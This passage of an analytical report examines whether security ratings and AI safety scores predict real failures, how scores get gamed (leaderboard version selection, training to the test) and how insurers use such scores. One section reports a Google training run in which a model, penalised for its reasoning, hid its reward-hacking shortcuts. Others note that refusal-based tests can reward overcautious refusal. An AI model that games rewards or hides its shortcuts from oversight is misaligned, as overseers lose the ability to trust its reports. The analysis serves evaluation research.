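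Across the industry, growing use may account for much of the rise in incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compared an index of incidents with an index of usage and found that usage was growing substantially faster. Incidents per use may therefore be falling even as the total rises. But the incident index is very rough because it mixes actual harm with blocked attempts at misuse and unproven allegations in lawsuits. The usage index mostly covers consumers, so the result might not apply to businesses that use agents.

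Disclosure could also make companies with good grades look worse. The Institute rewards companies for publishing information, and a company that publishes more will probably report more of its own failures. Other companies have good reason to stay quiet, because a written record of harm can become evidence against them in court (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). The companies that understand a failure best are often the most reluctant to document it for this reason.

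This explanation fits the agent incidents well. Outsiders can rarely see what happens in a company's test environment, so the public usually learns about an escape only if the company reports it or another organisation notices an intruder. The explanation fits the earlier incidents less well. Companies seem to have been the first to reveal only about three of the events on the Institute's list. Most of the others, including xAI's images and the lawsuits against OpenAI, came out through courts, journalists, researchers or officials, so companies had little control over whether the public learned about them.

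News coverage may have a similar effect. The four lowest-ranked companies in December were Meta, in sixth place, and three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. English-language journalists probably miss more incidents at Chinese companies than at American ones, which would make the bottom of the ranking look safer than it is.

Exposure and disclosure can combine, as in an invented example where a large company has a good safety grade and a small one has a poor grade.

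| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 400 million | 20 million |
| Serious incidents in a year | 80 | 10 |
| Incidents per 10 million users | 2 | 5 |
| Share that becomes public | 75% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 60 | 2 |
| Recorded incidents per 10 million users | 1.5 | 1 |

The large company has 30 times as many recorded incidents, but each of its users faces less than half the risk. In this example, the grades are right and the incident record is misleading. Dividing recorded incidents by the number of users helps but still gives the wrong answer, because the small company hides most of its failures. A researcher would also need to estimate how many incidents never become public, or count only those that outsiders would discover even if the company hid them.

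The real figures for these companies are unknown, so the same incident record could appear whether the grades predict failures well or not at all. A buyer can't conclude from the incidents that Anthropic is riskier than DeepSeek, or from Anthropic's better grade that its products will fail less often.

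## How scores are raised without lowering risk

A score that predicts failures today may stop predicting them once companies have a reason to raise their scores. Gaming means raising a score without lowering risk. A company can fix only the faults that affect its score, dispute the findings, choose which version of a product to submit, or train a model on material that resembles the test. All four can also be legitimate, and some can make a system safer.

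### Fixing only what the score counts

A visible fault may cause breaches, or it may only be a sign that the company is careless. An intruder can get in through an unpatched server, so patching it lowers the risk whatever the company's motive. An expired certificate on a forgotten test page is mostly a sign of carelessness, and the company can renew it in a few minutes without becoming any more careful.

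In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 companies are careless, and only they have expired certificates. Each year, 10% of the careless companies and 2% of the others have a breach, for a total of 28. A rater that flags expired certificates catches 10 of the 28, and the companies it flags are 5 times as likely to have a breach as the rest (a relative risk of 5). Then half of the careless companies renew their certificates and change nothing else. The rater now catches only 5 of the 28 breaches, but its relative risk is still about 4.1. Gaming can therefore halve the number of breaches a score catches while lowering the relative risk, which raters like to advertise, by less than a fifth.

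Companies want to know which repairs would raise their score, and by how much. Hanad, Acheli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* that answering them can expose a rater's secret formula. If a score is a weighted sum of 40 checks, a customer could ask how passing each check would change its score, and 40 exact answers would reveal all the weights. The customer could then make the repairs that raise its score most easily instead of the most useful ones.

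The researchers get approximate answers by training a second program to imitate a commercial rater's email security score, which runs from 0 to 100. The rater's archive held 375,408 records, but many had identical check results, leaving 5,188 distinct sets. Each set represents an email configuration, and one organisation can have several. For organisations the program had not seen, its estimate of the current score was off by 0.78 points on average.

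It did much worse at predicting the effects of repairs. The researchers tested two repairs: publishing a list of the servers allowed to send a company's email (SPF), and publishing instructions for handling messages that fail such checks (DMARC).

| Repair | Cases tested | Average predicted gain | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding SPF | 8 | 10.1 points | 15.0 points |
| Adding DMARC | 51 | 9.7 points | 8.2 points |

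The typical error is close to the predicted gain for DMARC and larger than the gain for SPF. In three of the DMARC cases, the program predicted a small loss when the reference gain was 25 points. Another model, which estimates each prediction's reliability, marked these three as doubtful. But the predictions it accepted were still off by an average of 6.9 points, so a company couldn't plan its spending around them.

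Vaguer answers reveal less about the formula but are also less useful to the customer. Hanad and colleagues didn't test how much of the formula someone could reconstruct by asking the program many questions. Because the program imitates current scores so closely, a copy of it might be nearly as good as the formula.

Twenty-five points is a large gain for publishing one record. The record makes the company's email harder to forge, which mainly protects the people who would receive the forgeries. It does much less to stop an intruder who has stolen a password.

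About half of the indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index concern disclosures and public positions, so an AI developer could also raise its grade without changing any of its models. However, publishing a safety plan lowers risk if the developer then has to follow it or if outsiders find mistakes in it.

### Disputing the findings

A successful dispute corrects the rater's records but doesn't change the company's machines. It lowers risk only indirectly, for example if the company discovers a forgotten server while checking the rater's list. Many disputes are still justified, because raters sometimes attribute machines to the wrong organisation.

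Miessler, a security practitioner who has read several raters' reports, describes findings about domains and systems that didn't belong to the company, and about ports listed as open that weren't. The company and the rater then exchange contradictory evidence, and the company may lose deals in the meantime. This is one person's account, and raters don't appear to publish how many disputes they receive, how many they accept, or how much scores change afterwards, so outsiders can't tell how often a dispute is an honest correction.

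In 2017, the US Chamber of Commerce drew up principles for handling such disputes. *Principles for fair and accurate security ratings* (Voci, 2022) lists 44 supporters, including Bitsight, SecurityScorecard, FICO and RiskRecon, and large companies such as JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft. Under the principles, any organisation may see and challenge its own rating, even if it isn't a customer. Raters should mark a rating as disputed until they settle the matter, and give customers notice before changing their methods. Commercial agreements should not directly affect a rating.

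These rules are sensible, but they mostly protect companies from scores that are too low. Buyers have no equivalent right to challenge scores that are too high, so corrections will still tend to raise scores.

Under the principles, raters should also validate their methods and provide the historical performance of their models, which could reveal when a score has stopped being predictive. But they should not publicise individual organisations' ratings. This restriction is sensible because a public list of weak companies would help attackers, but it also means outside researchers usually need a rater's cooperation to test its scores, as the researchers who studied hospitals did.

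### Choosing which version to submit

Security raters scan whatever they can find, so a company has little control over what they score. AI developers often have more. The best-documented example is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, a leaderboard for the general quality of models rather than their safety. Visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site gives each model a strength, π, and assumes that

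> chance that model A beats model B = π(A) ÷ (π(A) + π(B))

It then finds the strengths that best fit the votes and converts them to scores. This works only if the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these contests and 243 models. It found that some developers had privately tested many unnamed versions and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

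To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from the noise. LMArena also says that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer.

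The two sides disagree about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replies that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

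A standard statistical result helps here. If all the versions are equally good and each score has a random error with standard deviation σ, the best score will on average be too high by

> 1.5σ with 10 versions, 2.0σ with 27, and 2.25σ with 50

LMArena's 11 points would imply a σ of about 5. The margins on the two identical copies' scores were about ±20 points, which implies a σ of about 10 if they are 95% intervals. With a σ of 10, the best of 27 equal versions would gain about 20 points by luck, enough to pass several rivals but far less than 100 points.

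The part of the gain that came from luck disappears as new votes arrive. If the versions really differ, the developer keeps the gain from choosing the one that Arena's visitors like best. LMArena considers this good, since a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Buyers benefit too, provided they want what the visitors want and can get the same version.

Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard that differed from the one it released publicly. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the entered version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the public version separately.

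Neither side was neutral, since many of the researchers, including Singh, worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. But LMArena did change its rules. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, the policy LMArena (2025) published in May made the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. By April 2026, a developer that wanted a score before a model's public release had to confirm in writing that the tested model was the one it would release. Arena (2026) says it will remove the model if the released one differs.

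These changes deal with luck and substitution but not selection. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score permanently and limit the number of private versions, perhaps to three at a time. In an earlier comment on the dispute, Willison said the discarded scores would help people judge how well a developer is doing.

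No comparable audit of a safety leaderboard appears to exist, but the same arithmetic would apply. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, each of which fails 5% of the time, and tests each on 200 prompts. The average version will fail 10 prompts, but the best will typically fail only about four. The developer could truthfully report a 2% failure rate for a model that is no safer than the other 26. If the versions differ in safety, picking the best is good practice, provided the developer releases the version it submitted.

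### Training to the test

Singh and colleagues also measured how much a developer could gain from training on the leaderboard's data. They trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data but with different shares of Arena conversations. They compared each copy with a rival model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against the rival model | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
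|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge stayed flat or fell slightly. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human voters, so the result doesn't show that anyone could double their win rate on the live site. The researchers had already answered that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from ordinary models and might be weaker for models trained to do well on ArenaHard. The experiment is good evidence of overfitting to one kind of question, but weaker evidence of how large the effect would be on the leaderboard itself.

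Training can also teach a model to hide a fault. Models in training sometimes find a shortcut that earns a high mark without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any product, in which a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

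If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46. Someone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have seen a big improvement while the number of unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model mentioned its shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

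Training that raises a test score lowers risk when the improvement carries over to other situations. In Anthropic's experiments with fictional dilemmas, the improvement carried over in a model trained on ethical advice but not in one trained on scenarios like those in the test. An outside scorer would need a second, different test to tell the two models apart.

### Whether safety tests measure general ability

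A developer may also raise a safety score just by building a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested for this in 26 chat models. It combined scores from 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one measure of general ability, using the weights that captured the most variation between models. It then calculated the rank correlation between this measure and each safety test, with the safety tests scored so that higher meant safer.

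| Test | What it covers | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Social bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Resisting the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

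The average correlation between two ability tests was 0.675, so the first three safety tests were at least as closely tied to ability as ability tests are, on average, to one another. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, so the effects of ability would partly cancel out in a safety average that combined it with ETHICS.

Ren and colleagues measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in two ways. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, because it also rewards a model for being right. The other measure, which only compares confidence with accuracy, had a correlation of 0.20. A developer could report the Brier score and present a gain in accuracy as a gain in calibration.

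General ability raises the same problem for AI safety scores as company size does for security ratings. A more capable model may really make fewer dangerous mistakes, so a test isn't worthless just because its scores correlate with ability. But a buyer who already knows how capable a model is may learn little more from its ETHICS score. Many of the researchers who reported this correlation worked at the Center for AI Safety, whose own Risk Index uses tests that correlate little with ability, so they had some interest in the conclusion.

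The models in that study are now old, and later evidence is more mixed. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks. Those meant to measure the same ability usually ranked models similarly, but those meant to measure the same aspect of safety did not. If general ability drove most safety scores, the safety benchmarks should agree more. According to the paper, low agreement doesn't prove the tests are bad, because a concept such as fairness may have several unrelated parts.

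*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found three separate traits behind eight safety tests of 134 models, one of which was strictness. Scores on two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests correlated at 0.89 with each other, but at between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises models for refusing harmless requests. Making a model refuse more of everything could therefore raise its score on the first two tests and prevent some harmful answers, but also many useful ones. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that researchers still generally measure safety by refusals, although some newer work also considers whether the answer is helpful.

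More capable agents may get worse safety scores. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and found preliminary evidence in several that more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own. It classed 24 of the 40 as "safety-only", a design that could reward an agent for doing very little. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared agent tests on 18 models and could not establish that the tests measured a single underlying safety trait. Two of the tests had ranked models in opposite orders in a smaller sample, but this pattern disappeared in the larger one, which is a good reason to distrust conclusions from a few models.

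### Hidden tests, rotated questions, audits and published formulas

Secret questions are harder to train on, but they rarely stay secret from the developer. As Singh and colleagues point out, a developer that runs its own model receives every question that Arena's visitors send to the model. A safety tester who uses the developer's servers also reveals its questions to the developer. Secrecy doesn't prevent selection either, because a developer can pick the best of 27 versions without seeing the questions. Secrecy also prevents readers from finding mistakes in the test.

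Regularly replacing the questions limits how much old ones can help raise a score. Arena's visitors write new questions every day, but some repeat earlier ones, which makes this less effective. In the researchers' sample, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or about 9% counting near-copies. The ArenaHard experiment suggests that a model can also benefit from learning the general style of the questions.

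Rotating the questions also means that scores from different periods are no longer comparable. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 contests among four models, changing the type of question halfway through. The final ranking differed depending on whether they retired one model at that point or kept all four. At the time of their study, Arena had stopped testing 205 of its 243 public models without announcing it. A safety leaderboard could avoid the problem by running its new questions on the old models too, as long as those models are still available.

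Publishing a formula lets outsiders check a score and lets companies see what to fix. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains, for example, that one measure of agents' reliability now counts failures per command, and that many models' scores moved as a result. Bitsight also publishes its weights. But companies may go after the easiest points, and how much harm this does depends on what the formula rewards. A company that games a formula rewarding fast patching still ends up with patched servers. If the formula rewards tidy certificates or the number of documents published, keeping it secret may preserve some predictive value for a while, but improving it would be safer.

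Random audits are the most direct check, because they examine the product or company itself. An auditor could buy access to a released model under an ordinary customer's name and repeat the test, which would catch a developer that had submitted a special version. An insurer could inspect the internal networks of a few randomly chosen companies with good ratings, which would show whether they had fixed only what a scan can see. Audits are expensive, so they would have to be rare, and the penalties would have to be large enough to make up for that. If an auditor checks one submission in ten, a developer can still expect to gain by cheating unless the penalty is roughly ten times the potential gain. Arena's penalty, removal from the leaderboard until a new test, may not be enough.

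## What insurers do with security ratings and AI scores

Insurers have unusually good reasons to find out whether a score works, because they lose money when they misjudge a client's risk. Their claims files also include losses that never became public. If an insurer has compared scores with claims for years and still charges more for a bad score, that is fairly good evidence that the score predicts losses.

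These incentives can lead insurers to estimate risk well, as they did for nuclear power. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, insurers once expected one serious accident in about 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report of the period expected one in 20,000 years. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude, despite having very little data. This is only one success, and the paper that cites it argues that insurers should cover more AI.

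### Why buying a score is weak evidence

An insurer can profit from a score that barely predicts anything. In an invented example, 10,000 clients each pay $5,000 a year, 200 of them make a claim, and the average claim costs $200,000. A rating flags 500 of the clients.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 500 | 9,500 |
| Claims | 15 (3%) | 185 (1.9%) |
| Average cost of claims per client | $6,000 | about $3,900 |
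| Premium per client | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The insurer loses an average of $1,000 a year on each flagged client, so turning all 500 away would save it $500,000 a year. If the ratings cost $100,000, they are well worth buying. Yet 97% of the flagged clients make no claim, and the AUC is about 51%, barely better than guessing.

Cyber insurers also have less at stake than their premiums suggest, because they pass about half of those premiums to reinsurers, which carry part of their losses. When competition for clients is intense, an insurer that asks hard questions may lose business. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. If they are right, an insurer's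 use of a rating may be weak evidence that the rating predicts well.

### How cyber insurers use outside scans

Cyber insurers used to rely mainly on questionnaires and manual assessments. Applicants often answer questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, and the answers describe the company at only one moment in the year. Over the past decade, insurers have increasingly turned to outside-in scans, which take minutes. This has let them sell more policies to small and medium-sized companies, which would cost too much to inspect in detail.

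Insurers still examine large clients with complicated risks more closely. They seem to rely on scans most for small policies, which suggests that low cost is a large part of their appeal.

Insurance Times (2023) reported that SecurityScorecard and Marsh McLennan recommend using ratings to decide which applicants to accept. SecurityScorecard's Mike Woodward added that ratings can fill gaps in application forms, though he was describing his own company's product. Bitsight has said that its users write more than half of all cyber insurance premiums. Even if they do, that doesn't show how much the ratings affect decisions, because an insurer could screen small applicants with Bitsight and price its largest policies by hand, and all of its premiums might still count towards the total.

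Prices also depend on facts that a scan can't easily detect. Some cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, monitoring individual devices and keeping reliable backups. These are mostly internal controls, like the automated hardening that stood out in Marsh McLennan's questionnaire study.

An insurer can repeat a scan during the policy period and warn clients about newly discovered flaws. It needs the individual findings to do this, because an overall rating doesn't identify which server to patch. Warnings that prevent breaches also make the ratings look less accurate when someone tests them against insurance claims.

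Scans can also help insurers without predicting which client will fail, by showing which clients share software or suppliers. If breaches at 1,000 clients are unrelated, the insurer can expect a fairly steady number of claims each year. But if 500 of those clients use the same cloud provider, one failure at the provider could produce 500 claims in a day. Insurers call this accumulation risk. The clients' security ratings don't reveal it, since all 500 could have an A.

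### Exclusions for generative AI

AI insurance is at a much earlier stage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from "silent cover", meaning policies that don't mention AI but may still cover the losses. The figure is necessarily rough because insurers have collected little information about how their clients use AI. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that silent wording could lead to disputes over claims.

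Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI explicitly. The Insurance Services Office, part of the risk-data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for American insurers. In January 2026, it introduced three optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover injuries to other people and damage to their property. Allen reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, mostly these three, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of the filings.

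Mills (2026), in *Morningstar DBRS Links AI Failures to Credit Ratings*, reports a much larger number, about 2,370 filings in force across 49 states by July 2026, but gives no source. The two figures may be compatible, since they would imply about 40 filings per group, which is plausible if most groups file separately in many states. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) also describes an increase in filings.

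A filing gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion, but the insurer may never add it to a policy. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to use the one it filed. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that other policies, including cyber and property insurance, may still pay for some AI losses.

Allen also cites a table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, showing whether eight kinds of policy cover 14 AI risks. Cover is available in 13 of the 112 combinations, limited in nine and excluded in 90. These counts make the gap in cover look larger than it is, because a business needs only one policy to cover each risk. But some of the risks have no cover under any of the eight.

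Under the broadest exclusions, a safety score can't affect coverage. W.R. Berkley's wording removes cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a client with excellent safeguards would lose cover along with a careless one. Allen takes this as a sign that insurers can't yet tell good AI risks from bad ones. Insurers may also fear that one failure could affect thousands of clients that use the same model, and a better score for each client wouldn't remove that danger.

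### Specialist insurers and the tests they require

A few specialists sell insurance that explicitly covers AI, and some ask for detailed evidence about the system. Munich Re has offered aiSure since 2018. Armilla, a newer firm, sells policies on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's of London market. Armilla says in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* that it uses outside evaluations and certificates when deciding on cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) insures clients that pass its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1.

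| Insurer or agent | What it covers | Evidence it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that misses an agreed accuracy or error rate | In at least one case, its own evaluation of the system |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false output and breaches of regulation | Outside evaluations and certificates, including ISO 42001 |
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | AIUC-1 certification, with outside tests every three months |

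Insurers can learn different things from each certificate. ISO 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages its AI. It requires testing but sets no minimum score, and it doesn't mention hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards against hallucinations and a minimum result in standard tests. STAR for AI, a standard from the Cloud Security Alliance, which created RiskRubric, requires testing but, like ISO 42001, sets no minimum result.

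AIUC-1 therefore provides more direct evidence of how a system behaves, but it dates only from 2025, so there has been little time to learn whether certified agents cause fewer claims. AIUC also has mixed incentives, because a lax standard would lead to more claims on its policies but a strict one would put off customers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which compares these standards, discloses that three of its authors, including the lead author, work for AIUC.

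Other insurers ask for less or cover less. Beazley asks applicants structured questions about how they govern AI. Coalition announced cover for reputational harm from deepfakes in December 2025, according to IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*. The specialists' limits are also low, with Armilla offering up to $25 million per client and AIUC up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

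### Whether insurers price on public AI scores

No insurer appears to set prices from a public AI safety score such as the Future of Life Institute's grades, RiskRubric or a model leaderboard. Specialist insurers look at a client's own system, usually with the client's cooperation, which is much closer to an inspection than to a rating made from the outside.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose authors include staff from insurers and brokers, recommends using test results in prices. In simplified form, its formula is

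> premium = (cost per failure × failures per use × number of uses × adjustments) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The adjustments cover the system's design, the client's sector and the risk of many clients failing at once. Until insurers have enough claims data, they would estimate failures per use by testing the client's system under realistic conditions. The paper describes public benchmarks as useful for "triage and trend-spotting" but less useful for pricing, because two products built on the same model can have very different safeguards and uses.

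Even a realistic test may not be accurate enough to price a policy. Suppose a client's agent performs a million tasks a year, each failure costs $10,000, and tests suggest one failure in 100,000 tasks. The expected loss is $100,000, and with a 20% profit margin and no other adjustments, the premium is $125,000. The median error in OpenAI's simulation of ChatGPT was a factor of 1.5. If the insurer's estimate were too low by that factor, the expected loss would be $150,000 and the policy would lose money.

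Errors in both directions could partly cancel out across many clients if the errors were unrelated. But if most clients used the same model and the tests missed one of its faults, the insurer would undercharge all of those clients. This could easily happen, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments.

The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re is also pessimistic about public tests. Allen cites its June 2026 analysis, which concluded that insurers can't properly evaluate the most advanced models. Developers restrict access to some of these models, and many public benchmarks have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between them. Insurers therefore have to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

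Insurers will use an outside score if they trust it. In the United States, the Insurance Services Office rates communities' fire protection from 0 to 105.5, using facts such as water supply and firefighters' training. Many property insurers use the result to set prices. AI scores aren't yet backed by anything like the loss records that insurers have for fires.

### What the first AI losses can teach an insurer

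*Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits. Deepfakes and copyright disputes are the most prominent kinds of harm. Companies that use AI rather than develop it barely appear in the data.

This matters because most of a typical insurer's clients are companies of this kind. A record dominated by deepfakes and copyright cases is little help in pricing cover for a bank's customer service agent. The record also doesn't show that such clients are safe, since they may have had few losses so far, settled complaints privately, or claimed on ordinary policies without anyone recording that AI was involved.

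Lawsuits and incidents are also poor substitutes for claims. A lawsuit may fail, and public incident databases rarely record what an incident cost. To set a price, an insurer needs to know how often clients like its own have losses and how large those losses are. It can't work out either from the study's 713 incidents without also knowing how many companies were using AI and for what.

The known costs vary enormously. Air Canada paid 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave a customer false information. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to fraudsters who used deepfakes of its executives, and Anthropic's settlement cost $1.5 billion. The three costs average about $508 million. Without Anthropic's, the average is about $12.5 million, roughly 40 times lower. These well-known cases are not a fair sample, but they show how much one large loss could change an insurer's estimate.

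Generative AI lawsuits in the United States grew by 978% from 2021 to 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Allen describes the count as cumulative, so it could only rise, and it isn't adjusted for growth in AI use.

Without good records, insurers rely on judgement. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in 2025 and acknowledged that most answers reflected "views and opinions rather than data". *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a survey in which nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters surveyed thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing AI agents. The respondents and questions differed, but the gap suggests that some underwriters are too optimistic.

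### The CSIS proposals

In his paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Allen proposes four measures to help an AI insurance market develop in the United States.

The government would first build a national database of AI incidents. Companies could report most incidents voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots report near misses, but would have to report severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. Allen expects insurers to use the reports to estimate base rates, for which they would also need estimates of how many failures go unreported and how much companies use AI.

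Federal and state officials would also form a working group on AI exclusions. It would recommend how broad exclusions should be, map the risks that businesses can't insure, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. Starting in 2019, Lloyd's introduced a similar requirement for cyber risk. Clearer policies would make it easier for insurers to record AI claims separately, which they would need to do before comparing claims with any score.

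Allen proposes covering catastrophic losses in layers. In one version, a company would cover roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund would pay the next tens of billions, and the government would cover losses beyond that. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that the government's terrorism insurance programme works in practice as a subsidy and may have encouraged risk-taking. The layers are meant to reduce this problem by making companies and their competitors pay first.

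The fourth measure is to license independent organisations that verify AI systems. Connecticut has passed a law allowing up to five of them in a trial that starts in July 2027. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, sponsored Allen's paper.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could shop around in the same way for a favourable credit rating. Allen replies that the state would license the verifiers, and that the Connecticut and Ohio plans forbid verifiers' staff from working for the companies they check or owning shares in them. He adds that an insurer relying on a verification would still risk its own money.

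These rules would help, but a verifier would still earn its fees from the companies it judges, and a developer could still pick the most lenient of five verifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* instead recommends the system used for car safety. American car insurers fund an institute that tests cars, and they want accurate results because they pay for crashes. If the law required AI developers to buy liability insurance, their insurers would have a similar reason to want accurate tests.

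Ohio's proposed law would also make it harder to test whether verification predicts failures. Courts would presume that a verified company was not liable for the harms its verification covered, unless the person suing had strong evidence of misconduct or concealment. Verified companies would probably lose fewer lawsuits even if their systems caused as much harm as before. Verification would then appear to predict safety in insurance claims data, when the lower losses would be partly due to legal protection.

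Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, doubt that the market needs much help. They argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that specialist cover will develop as it did for cyber risk. Allen answers persuasively that better information would speed this up. Allen also argues that a government guarantee would cost nothing if nobody ever needed it, but overlooks the possibility that companies would take more risks because they expected the government to pay.

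### A mutual insurer owned by AI companies

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani and two colleagues at AIUC, proposes that the companies developing the most advanced AI should insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Because members would pay for each other's accidents, the mutual would have reason to enforce safety standards, review incidents and fund shared research. Dattani et al. argue that courts are too slow, and that most lawsuits end in settlements instead of expert investigations.

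After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators created an organisation to inspect plants and share incident data, and a mutual insurer that charged safer plants lower premiums. Serious accidents became much rarer, though other changes may partly explain the decline.

A mutual insurer could also be better placed than any outside scorer to learn which measurements predict failures, because its members could give it test results, reports of near misses and records of internal use, and it would know what each accident cost. But it might keep its findings private, which would leave buyers no better informed.

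The small number of members is a serious weakness. The United States has roughly 100 commercial reactors but only a handful of leading AI developers. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance per year of causing a $10 billion loss. Each would pay $200 million a year to cover its expected losses, giving the mutual $1 billion. A single accident would use up ten years of premiums, and the chance of at least one each year is almost 10%. With 100 members facing the same risks, the mutual would collect $20 billion a year, enough to cover two accidents.

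The members would also be fierce competitors. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan for shared liability that would give each company a financial reason to monitor its rivals and cooperate with them on safety. Many of the largest American law firms already belong to mutuals despite competing for clients. But members that own their insurer may agree to keep its standards easy to meet, and competition law could limit what they can decide together.

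Any insurance can make clients less careful, because the insurer will pay for part of the damage. An article from LawAI, a legal research group, accepts this but argues that insurers can still reduce harm when clients had too little reason to be careful before they were insured. For example, a homeowner gains nothing from protecting the neighbours' houses against fire, but an insurer that covers the whole street does. The argument could apply to AI developers if others would bear much of the harm from an accident.

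*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) argues that traditional insurance can't handle the most extreme AI risks. It proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The price of such a bond would act as a public forecast backed by investors' money, though it could take decades to learn whether forecasts of such rare events were accurate.

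## What a fair test of AI safety scores would need

In a fair test, researchers would record the scores first, wait for incidents, and then check whether the scores improved on a forecast that anyone could make without them. Researchers have come close to this by comparing car safety ratings with road deaths, and credit ratings with defaults. AI safety scores could be tested in a similar way, but this would require many more scored systems and better incident records than researchers have now.

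### The design, step by step

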